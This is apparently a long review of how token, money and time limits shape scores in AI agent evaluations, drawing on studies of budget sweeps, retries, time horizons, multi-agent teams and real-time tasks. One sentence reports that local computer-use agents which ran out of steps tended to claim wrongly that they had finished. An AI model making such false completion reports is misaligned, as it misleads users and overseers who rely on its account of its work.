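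The experiments combined three ways of helping agents use more compute. The first was a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment, and up to 100 million in the cybersecurity tests. The second was context compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its record with a summary so that it can keep working when the record would otherwise be too long to read. The third was letting agents submit up to 999 answers per run. Compaction was available in every run of the main experiment, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

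The table compares the tested budgets with those that published evaluations typically use. Where the usual budgets span a range, it uses the highest. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
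| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. But the gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because the tested budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. The score rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as it did on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points is itself rough, because it amounts to less than one and a half of the test's twelve problems.

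AISI's account for general readers, *More compute, more capability*, gives a much larger figure for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, though AISI doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The two accounts are compatible because this one starts from 1 million tokens and the other from 7.3 million or 16 million. Claims about whether extra compute helps are therefore hard to interpret without the starting budget.

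In AISI's set of short cybersecurity exercises, about 8% of tasks needed a budget of more than 10 million tokens to solve, and some needed up to 50 million. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

### When the curve goes flat

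A flat curve can mean that the agent has reached the limit of its ability, or that the rules of the test prevented it from using its full budget. McFadyen and colleagues had a separate language model compare an agent's answers, and they ended the run when it judged three or more in a row to be equivalent, to avoid paying for endless repetition. On HealthBench, this rule ended every run in which the agent received no feedback before it had used its 10 million tokens. The flat curve therefore means that the agents settled on an answer early, not that they worked for 10 million tokens without improving.

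The same rule ended 92% of the runs without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, about a third of these runs used up their tokens, which is consistent with a curve that was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level when its final slope is less than one point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. By that standard, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten models on the short cybersecurity exercises.

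A true plateau can occur at high or low performance. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, both the oldest model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) eventually stopped improving with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 lacked the ability to go further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

Other experiments have found that larger budgets brought little improvement. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) raised the limit from 15 to 100 steps for agents that run on a user's own hardware, and most improved little or not at all. Agents that had run out of steps under the lower limit now tended to claim wrongly that they had finished. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), all the models did better with more tokens, but most levelled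 off far below their maximum budget. Researchers have since disputed what METR's cost data show. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that larger budgets helped models released from November 2025 onward more than earlier ones. A cap that made no difference to older models may therefore hold back newer ones.

### One long attempt or several short ones

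An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long run or on ten separate runs of a million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by cutting their recorded runs at the shorter length and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. At the full budget, ten short runs did better than one long run on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten short runs pull ahead |
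|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Success on HealthBench here means scoring above 0.38. The large gain from fresh attempts confirms that the agents could produce successful answers they didn't reach in single long runs, where the curve was flat. But the comparison assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the one good run, which is much easier to build for code than for medical advice.

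On the three benchmarks that involve working in a computer environment, where short runs often end before the agent has made any progress, splitting the budget helped only near the cap. Splitting also generally helped newer models less, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

Long runs behave differently from retries because the agent builds on earlier work. If the agent were just retrying with the same small chance of success each time, the longest tenth of runs would take at least 22 times as many tokens as the shortest tenth. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, reports a much narrower spread on individual tasks. An agent has little chance of solving a given task until it has done a certain amount of work, and then its chance rises steeply. The success rate across a whole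 benchmark rises more smoothly because each increase in the budget lets the agent solve a few more tasks.

Retries can still become the better use of compute late in a run. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) studied open-ended problems in which every submission receives a score, such as fitting shapes into a small space. It compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If one competitor makes *n* independent attempts and another makes *m*, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first competitor wins are *n* to *m*. Ten times as many attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points on any problem, which gives a convenient standard for retries.

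The four agents in the study often beat this rate early in a run, but all of them eventually fell below it. Kimi K2.7 fell below it after 38 million tokens on one packing problem, so Liu and colleagues predicted that splitting a budget of 100 million tokens into three sessions would work best. Three sessions rated 264 points above one long session and 355 points above ten short ones, equivalent to winning 82% and 89% of comparisons, respectively. The point at which an agent fell below the rate differed between problems, so an evaluator would have to measure part of the curve before using it to divide the budget.

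Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and finds it increasingly hard to abandon. By contrast, the best human contestants on similar programming problems improved more with each doubling of their time than with the one before.

### Wider reach or fewer tokens

Budget sweeps can also separate different kinds of improvement between generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues measured three:

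- reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs
- reliability, how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach
- efficiency, how many output tokens it uses to solve them

An agent's score at a fixed budget combines its competence, speed and cost. If a new model solves the same tasks as an old one with half the tokens, it scores higher on a test that caps tokens, even though it can't do anything the old model couldn't do with more tokens.

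Later models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and greater reliability on all except HealthBench. They used significantly fewer tokens on four of the six. On TerminalBench, the fitted trend from the oldest model to the newest shows reach rising by 25 percentage points, reliability rising by 15, and token use falling by a third. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Efficiency also contributed in cybersecurity, where, by the same calculation, the newest model used a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on tasks of average difficulty.

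AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, but it hasn't yet published the analysis. Some of these declines may be due to chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task and make five runs each, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time. Repeated runs on those tasks would show which declines are real.

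### How a cap shortens time horizons

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Researchers estimate the time horizon by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, then finding where the curve crosses the stated rate.

A cap can change this estimate a lot. Suppose an agent with unlimited tokens would solve 90% of one-hour tasks and 85% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those points, plotted against the logarithm of task length, crosses 80% at about 38 hours. If a cap cuts off half of the eight-hour runs that would have succeeded, the success rate on those tasks falls to 42.5% and the estimated horizon drops to about two hours. Estimates of long horizons are also fragile because they can depend on extrapolation,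 as in this example, where 38 hours is far longer than any task in the test.

Caps affect long tasks most. AISI recorded the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. This minimum was proportional to the time a person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The exponent is uncertain because agents solve long tasks less often, which leaves fewer successful runs in which to find one that used few tokens, and because tasks that need more than the largest budget are missing from the data. AISI's rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, implies an even steeper rise.

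When AISI raised its cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. These are six- to sevenfold increases. If tokens had been the only obstacle, a budget twenty times as large should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold, so the agents must also have failed on long tasks for other reasons.

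The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra budget. A trend 60% steeper would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. Any reported doubling time therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choice of budget.

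AISI describes its method as "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". This most likely means that, for each token budget, AISI counts only the successes achieved within that budget and fits a new curve. The penalty discourages extreme curves. Without it, a model that solves nearly everything can have no finite best estimate, because the data never show where its success rate starts to fall. The fit estimates what the model can do within each budget. It doesn't predict how runs still going at 50 million tokens would have ended.

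The 14-hour figure depends heavily on this fit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) says that the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap, so the cap alone explains its failures on that task. But Mythos Preview solved all six every time even with the cap, so the tasks were too easy to reveal that model's limit. There is good evidence that caps shorten measured horizons, but the size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain.

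### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

AISI's curves can't show whether extra compute does harm, because a right answer, once credited, stays credited. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) instead recorded the answer a model would give at each budget. They tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics exam. When a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the budget, they forced it to answer.

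DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. s1-32B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.8% between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. On the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly answered 220 after 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had concluded that it was overcounting and changed its answer to 198.

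The diminishing returns are clear, but the evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy is weaker. A fall of 0.9 percentage points on 60 problems is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also report that, from 12,000 tokens onward, DeepSeek-R1 changed right answers to wrong ones 79 times and wrong answers to right ones 24 times. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 to lose, so these counts can't be correct as the paper describes them. The added "Wait" might also have led the model to doubt a good answer. Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline in 312 answers that ran long without prompting, but those problems may have been harder.

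The best stopping point also depends on how hard the problem is. On MATH-500, it ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest. Overall accuracy on a benchmark can therefore keep rising with more tokens while accuracy on its easier problems falls.

### Cutting one line of reasoning at several points

If an evaluator runs a model once with 4,000 tokens and again with 8,000, the second answer may be better because of the larger budget or because the model happened to take a better approach. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, remove the second possibility by having the model write 16,000 tokens of reasoning once, cutting the text at various points from 1,000 tokens upward, and asking for an answer from each partial text. Each longer text begins with the shorter ones, so the difference between the answers at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens comes from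 the 4,000 tokens in between.

Truncation also makes the measurement more precise. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 equally difficult problems right at 4,000 tokens and 55 right at 8,000. With separate runs, the standard error of the five-point gain is about 7 points, so the gain could easily be chance. With truncation, the evaluator can count how many answers changed. If seven went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, the standard error is about 3 points, because the other 91 problems no longer add noise.

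Truncation measures how much a model gains by continuing a particular line of reasoning, which isn't always how much it would gain from having a larger budget from the start. A model that knew it had only 4,000 tokens might have reasoned more briefly and answered in time. The method also requires access to the full reasoning, which most commercial providers don't reveal, so Wu and colleagues used only open-weight models.

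They also barred the models from using tools, which made truncation simple. To truncate an agent's run, an evaluator would have to save the files and running programs at each cutoff along with the text, so that the agent could submit an answer from exactly the state it had reached. The evaluator could also restart the agent several times from the same saved state to see how much of its later success was luck.

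### What a sweep identifies, and its price

A single score can't show whether an agent had reached its limit or was still making progress when the evaluator stopped it. Two agents might both solve 40% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but with 50 million, one might still solve 40% and the other 60%. Testing each agent at several token budgets reveals that difference. It can also show whether a new model solves tasks that the old one couldn't at any tested budget, or solves the same tasks with fewer tokens.

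METR considers a single score adequate, without a full sweep, if the curve flattens early and the budget is reasonably large. But readers seldom know the budget. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked on the benchmarks they used, 69% gave no token limit.

The main cost is the runs at the largest budget, since those runs also provide the results for every smaller budget. In AISI's study with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. The expense grows quickly with the number of models and conditions. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, six models each attempted 398 tasks ten times, for a total of 23,880 runs.

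Each further gain also takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so if moving from 5 to 10 million tokens adds four points, the next four require another 10 million and the four after that another 20 million. AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at each budget to decide where to stop. This cost starts high because few runs succeed, falls as more succeed, and rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. Stopping where it is lowest is a sensible way to save money, but an evaluator looking for rare dangerous abilities may need to go well past that budget.

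Statistical models may reduce the number of tokens an evaluation needs. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, and could distinguish successive generations of AI models. These runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation, which allows five runs of 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks, can use nearly 27 billion. But Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so evaluators who need to know that still have to do long runs.

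## Experiments that compare agents under equal limits

To compare two agents fairly, evaluators have to hold both to the same limit, which they can set in tokens, money or time. The choice of unit matters because two agents that use the same number of tokens can differ several-fold in cost and running time.

### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

A token limit favours large models, because each of their tokens takes more computation and usually costs more. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives average prices for the Qwen3 family of $0.05 per million tokens for a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and $0.36 for one with 32 billion. An equal token limit therefore lets the larger model spend about seven times as much money. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), agents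 on a large model used about 42,000 to 44,000 tokens per task, which cost 3.5 to 4.1 cents. At the small model's price, the same tokens would have cost only 0.6 to 0.7 cents.

Giving each agent the same amount of money to spend removes that advantage but makes the result depend on providers' prices. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers studying models should avoid dollar costs, because prices fall over time and large providers can charge less for reasons unrelated to the model. It says buyers need dollar costs rather than a substitute such as model size, because they pay in dollars.

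Equal time limits favour agents that run on fast hardware or do several things at once, and can penalize agents that use few tokens. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), teams of agents used about 63,000 tokens per task, while single agents used about 85,000 on questions about sensor data. The teams still took 51% longer because they spent time coordinating. A token limit and a time limit would therefore have stopped different runs, though these figures don't show which design is better because the teams and single agents had different tasks.

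One solution is to compare agents under more than one kind of limit, with each set at several levels. *AgentBalance* (2025) presents a method for designing teams of agents and tests it at four token-cost limits and four time limits. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its teams led the closest rival reported by 10 points at the tightest token-cost limit and by just over 1 point at the loosest. On the programming problems in HumanEval, they scored slightly below a rival at the loosest limit. Testing only at the loosest token-cost limit would have hidden most of the method's advantage.

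### Rankings that change with the token limit

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested whether the best model changes with the token limit. They gave four models the same problems at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens and collected 56,476 answers. The models were LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3.3 70B, where B stands for billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The table shows the two best models at selected limits.

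| Benchmark | Token limit | Best model | Second-best model | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | yes |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | no |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | yes |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | yes |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | no |
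| GPQA | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | yes (p = 0.03) |
| GPQA | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | yes |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | no |

The reversal on GSM8K is convincing. LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 14 points at 256 tokens and trailed it by 17 points at 4,096. On MATH-500, the 70B model led clearly at intermediate token limits but lost first place at 4,096 by a margin that could be due to chance. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract of significant reversals on all three benchmarks.

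The 8B model probably led on GPQA because it finished more of its answers, not because it knew more science. At 512 tokens, both of the leading models scored below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. They could do worse than chance because an answer cut off by the limit counted as wrong.

To control for unfinished answers, Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on only the problems that all four had finished. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B still beat Qwen-3 32B on GSM8K, by 95.9% to 93.2%, and on GPQA, by 85.9% to 64.8%, although only 71 GPQA questions qualified. On MATH-500, the control moved Qwen-3 32B into first place, with 86.7%. Qwen-3 32B's answers are so long that it ran out of tokens on 60% of GPQA questions even at the largest limit.

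This control supports the rankings at 4,096 tokens, but showing a reversal also requires a reliable ranking at a small limit, where the four models finished few problems in common. The prompt asked for complete reasoning and didn't mention the limit, so it gave the models no cue to be brief. The rankings at small limits may therefore mostly reflect how much each model normally writes. Those rankings are useful to someone who has to impose such a limit, but they are poor evidence of which model reasons better.

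The paper also counts 1,193 cases in which a model finished with a right answer at one limit and a wrong answer at a larger one, and it attributes them to overthinking. That explanation seems unlikely, because the models didn't know the limit and the researchers used a setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next token. An answer that ends before the smaller limit should therefore be the same under the larger one. But Kapoor and colleagues note that models' outputs vary between runs even at this setting. LLaMA-3 8B, which ran on three different companies' services, accounted for 712 of the cases.

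These models and limits are small by 2026 standards. AISI allowed 10 million tokens per run in its mathematics experiments, about 2,400 times the largest limit in this study. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also left out dedicated reasoning models such as o1 and gave the models they tested no tools. Their results show that capability curves can cross, but not how often this happens with current agents.

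### Simple retries against complex agents

*AI Agents That Matter*, which first appeared in 2024, reported that trying again could match elaborate coding agents for less money. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published agents on HumanEval's 164 problems. All three tested their code on the examples in the problem description. If a test failed, LDB debugged the code, LATS explored other ways of writing it, and Reflexion had the model write about what went wrong before trying again.

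The researchers compared these agents with three simple baselines that used the same example tests. "Retry" ran a model until its code passed, up to five times. "Warming" did the same but made the model's output more random with each attempt. "Escalation" started with the cheap Llama-3 8B and switched to a more expensive model each time the code failed, ending with GPT-4.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the complex agents, with no statistically significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than LDB running on GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost. So the gains that developers had credited to debugging and reflection could have come from extra attempts.

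HumanEval suits retries because its problems are short and come with tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection might help more on harder work, such as the software repairs in SWE-bench. They also point out that o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, did better than GPT-4o with retries, even after accounting for the computing each used. Evidently, training a model to use extra computing well can achieve more than giving an ordinary model repeated attempts.

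Researchers later asked the same question about teams of agents, which often use more tokens than one agent working alone. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single models averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, in which two models debated, averaged 38.0%. At larger limits, a single model was also either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it.

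Tran and Kiela support this result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. The messages agents send each other come from the full record of the work, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the record does. A single agent that made perfect use of the full record would therefore do at least as well as a team that relied on the messages. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered records, so a good summary from another agent can still help.

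The exception was at a limit of 100 tokens, where the debating teams averaged 37.0% and the single models 29.0%. Tran and Kiela explain that neither design reasons usefully with so few tokens. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one kind of team scored 65.4% on one benchmark and the single model scored 36.8%, a suspiciously large gap for such a low limit. They found that Gemini didn't follow the requested limits closely, and that teams produced more visible reasoning under the same limit because they called the model several times. Evaluators who want to equalize tokens therefore have to count the tokens used, not just set the same limit.

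Teams of agents may help weaker models more than stronger ones. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), adding a separate planning agent modestly raised a weaker model's success rate but increased the cost per task from $0.56 to $0.80. With a stronger model, both designs solved about 79% of tasks, and the single agent was cheaper.

Retries can improve an agent's output without letting evaluators rank agents reliably. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that keeping the best of three attempts by a coding agent gave a small but consistent improvement. However, it also reports that evaluators needed tens of runs of each combination of agent and model to distinguish one from another.

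### Small models at the same cost

Whether a cheap model's extra attempts make up for its lower success rate depends on task difficulty. Alazraki and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models on 753 web-search and coding tasks that experts had timed. On tasks that took an expert up to 6 seconds, the 4B agent's success rate was 87% of the 32B agent's in search and 92% in coding. On tasks that took between 12.5 minutes and an hour, those figures fell to 25% and 17%.

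Each agent made one attempt per task, so the study doesn't measure what the small agent could do for the same money, but its figures allow a rough estimate. On the hardest coding tasks, the percentages correspond to 18 successes in 79 for the large agent and 3 for the small one. If their attempts were about equally long, seven by the small agent would cost as much as one by the large agent. If the small agent had a 3.8% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and a perfect checker, seven attempts would solve 24% of tasks, about the same as the large agent's 23%. If it can solve only the same three tasks every time, it stays at 3.8%. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the true figure is probably well below 24%.

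A weak checker makes the results worse. Alazraki and colleagues also tested FrugalGPT, a method that runs agents in turn until a trained model, the checker, accepts an answer. On the coding tasks, FrugalGPT solved 50.4% at an average price of $0.57 per million tokens, while the large agent alone solved 58.4% at $0.36. It solved less than half as many of the hardest tasks as the large agent because the checker couldn't reliably judge the answers.

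Choosing an agent before the work starts was more successful. Alazraki and colleagues propose an auction in which each agent writes a short plan, all the agents rate the plans, and the system runs the agent whose plan best balances quality and expected cost. With the auction, the system solved 67.3% of search tasks, versus 63.8% for the large agent alone, at a 42% lower price per token. On coding tasks, it solved 61.1%, versus 58.4%, at a 25% lower price. The smaller agents evidently solved some tasks that the large one would have failed.

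A small model can also reduce computation without lowering accuracy. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested 36 open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold. They found that recent small models did well on easy and medium tasks and fell behind mainly on hard ones. Using the recorded runs, they then simulated a cascade from GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) to GLM-4.7 (355 billion), with a time limit on the small model's attempt. The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours (running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors) than the large model alone, with no loss of accuracy. A router that knew each task's difficulty in advance would have saved only slightly more, at 17.9%.

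The saving comes with a longer wait, because some tasks run twice. It also depends on recognizing failures, because if the small model submits a wrong repair before the timeout, the large model can't take over until the error is caught. Small models can also be expensive to run. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved more tasks than GLM-4.7-Flash, but the researchers rejected it because the Qwen models took many more turns and so used more GPU time.

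Some small models now come close to large ones without any retries. On 93 software repairs, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, found success rates of 75.3% for GPT-5-mini and 80.6% for each of the three best models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is five tasks, which could easily be chance. A cheap agent can also be worth running alongside an expensive one. In their model, this pays when:

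value of a success × (1 − large agent's success rate) × small agent's success rate > small agent's cost

For the earlier hypothetical agents, with success rates of 60% and 40%, adding the fast agent at $0.25 pays off if a success is worth more than about $1.56. Like the formula for retries, this calculation assumes independent failures and a perfect checker, so the true threshold may be higher.

A user can't find out whether an agent needs help just by asking it. GPT-5-mini predicted on average that it would solve 61.4% of the tasks, 14 points below its actual score, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted 92.9% and solved 80.6%. The typical forecast of token use was 2% of the actual figure.

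Small models may also use a fixed number of tokens better by splitting them across several attempts, but the evidence is limited. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, gave Qwen3-8B 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. A single long attempt solved 20 of the 30 problems (66.7%), while three shorter attempts followed by a call that combined them solved 24 (80.0%). The same method did not improve the score of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on that exam.

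A single-attempt score underestimates a fast, cheap agent only when the agent's failures vary from run to run and a cheap, reliable checker can identify successful attempts. Routine software repairs with good tests often meet these conditions. For a fair comparison, evaluators must also spend the large model's budget in the way that gives it the best results, which may include retries.

### Tasks that do not wait for an answer

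In some tasks, speed is part of competence because the situation changes while the agent is thinking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one task, the agent messages the user's colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and must order it if nobody replies within three minutes.

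GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but solved none of the time-critical tasks. When the evaluators stopped counting the time it spent generating text, it solved 34.4% of them. The same change raised Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate on these tasks from 8.1% to 26.7%. Increasing GPT-5's effort from minimal to low to high raised its success rate on ordinary multi-step tasks from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but lowered its success rate on time-critical tasks from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero.

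The score with generation time removed separates agents that can't do the task from those that are merely too slow. But it would be the wrong score for choosing an agent to do the job, because an agent that orders a cab too late has still failed.

The best balance of speed and quality depends on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the fighting game *Street Fighter* and on simulated stock trading. They also sped up the models by storing some of the models' numbers less precisely, which makes the answers worse if taken too far.

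In the game, a 3B model that responded in about 0.2 seconds did best. The 1.5B model was faster but chose worse moves. Its extra speed didn't help because the game accepted only about five actions per second. In trading, a 14B model that responded in 0.71 seconds earned 26.5% in a day, while a 7B model that responded in 0.39 seconds lost 12.9%. The 7B model lost only 3.3% when it ran more slowly at full precision, because a model that trades badly can lose more money when it trades faster. The trading results cover only two stocks on one day, so the exact returns mean little, but the two experiments show that a smaller, faster model isn't always the best choice when time is short.

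Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, measure judgement and delay separately. Their synthetic tasks include deciding when a call centre must pause its recorder because a customer is reading out card details. The application keeps applying the model's latest answer until a newer one arrives, and the score is the share of time during which the decision being applied is correct. A model that always answers correctly but late would score:

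1 − (number of decision periods × delay) / total time

A decision period is a stretch of time in which the right decision stays the same, and the formula holds when the delay is shorter than every such period. If there are 20 periods in two minutes and each answer takes 2 seconds, an agent with perfect judgement scores only 67%. If events unfold four times more slowly, the same agent scores 92%.

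Lin and Wang averaged scores over a range of speeds, with new information arriving every 0.5 to 8 seconds. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 99.9% of the time when delay didn't count, but scored only 49.5% when it did. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, was right only 62.4% of the time when delay didn't count, but scored 58.5% when it did. Jev typically answered in 0.23 seconds, compared with 2.35 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

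Multiplying judgement by timing nearly reproduces these scores. With perfect answers at its actual delays, Jev would have scored 93.3%, and multiplying that by its judgement score of 62.4% gives 58.2%. GPT-6 Astra would have scored 49.5% with perfect answers, the same as its actual score, so delay accounts for almost all of its loss. This method separates competence from speed more cleanly than a correlation across models can, because the evaluators know both whether each answer was right and when it arrived.

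Turning off reasoning can raise a model's timed score if its accuracy doesn't fall too far. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Terra's untimed accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.9%, but its timed score rose from 52.1% to 55.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna's untimed accuracy fell from 89.9% to 43.5%, and its timed score fell from 45.5% to 30.9%. The best system used Perplexity's fast decision model for immediate answers and GPT-6 Astra to correct them, and scored 69.5%. Lin and Wang calculated that score from separate recordings of the two models, so it might not include delays caused by running them together.

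An untimed test would greatly understate Jev's competence at fast-moving work, but Jev loses its advantage when events slow down. When new information arrived every 8 seconds, GPT-6 Astra was right 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%. The overall ranking also depends on which speeds the average includes. GPT-6 Astra moved ahead of Jev when Lin and Wang left out intervals shorter than one second. An evaluator therefore needs to know how quickly events unfold in the real job before deciding how much speed should count.

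## What logs of past agent runs show about cost

Running agents at several budgets is expensive, but evaluators already have records of many thousands of finished runs. If a record lists the total cost so far at each step, an analyst can use it to estimate how the agent would have done on a smaller budget, without running it again. Such records are also central to a dispute about whether agents complete longer tasks mainly because people spend more on running them.

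### Lowering the budget after the run

An analyst can apply a lower budget to a finished run by counting it as a success only if it succeeded before its spending reached the new limit. McFadyen and colleagues drew their capability curves this way from runs they had made for the purpose, but the calculation works equally well on logs collected for other reasons.

Replaying a log can't show what a larger budget would have done, because the log ends where the run ended. For example, *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 comparison of security agents, took DeepSeek v4 Pro's Cybench runs, which had been capped at $0.75, and replayed them under a cap of $0.80. The success rate didn't fall, because the higher cap couldn't have stopped any run early.

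METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget is tight. A replay can't account for that either. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* didn't know their dollar limit, so a lower hidden cap would have stopped each run exactly where the replay does. For agents that can check their remaining budget, a replay gives only a rough estimate of what would happen under a lower cap.

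### Security agents on smaller budgets

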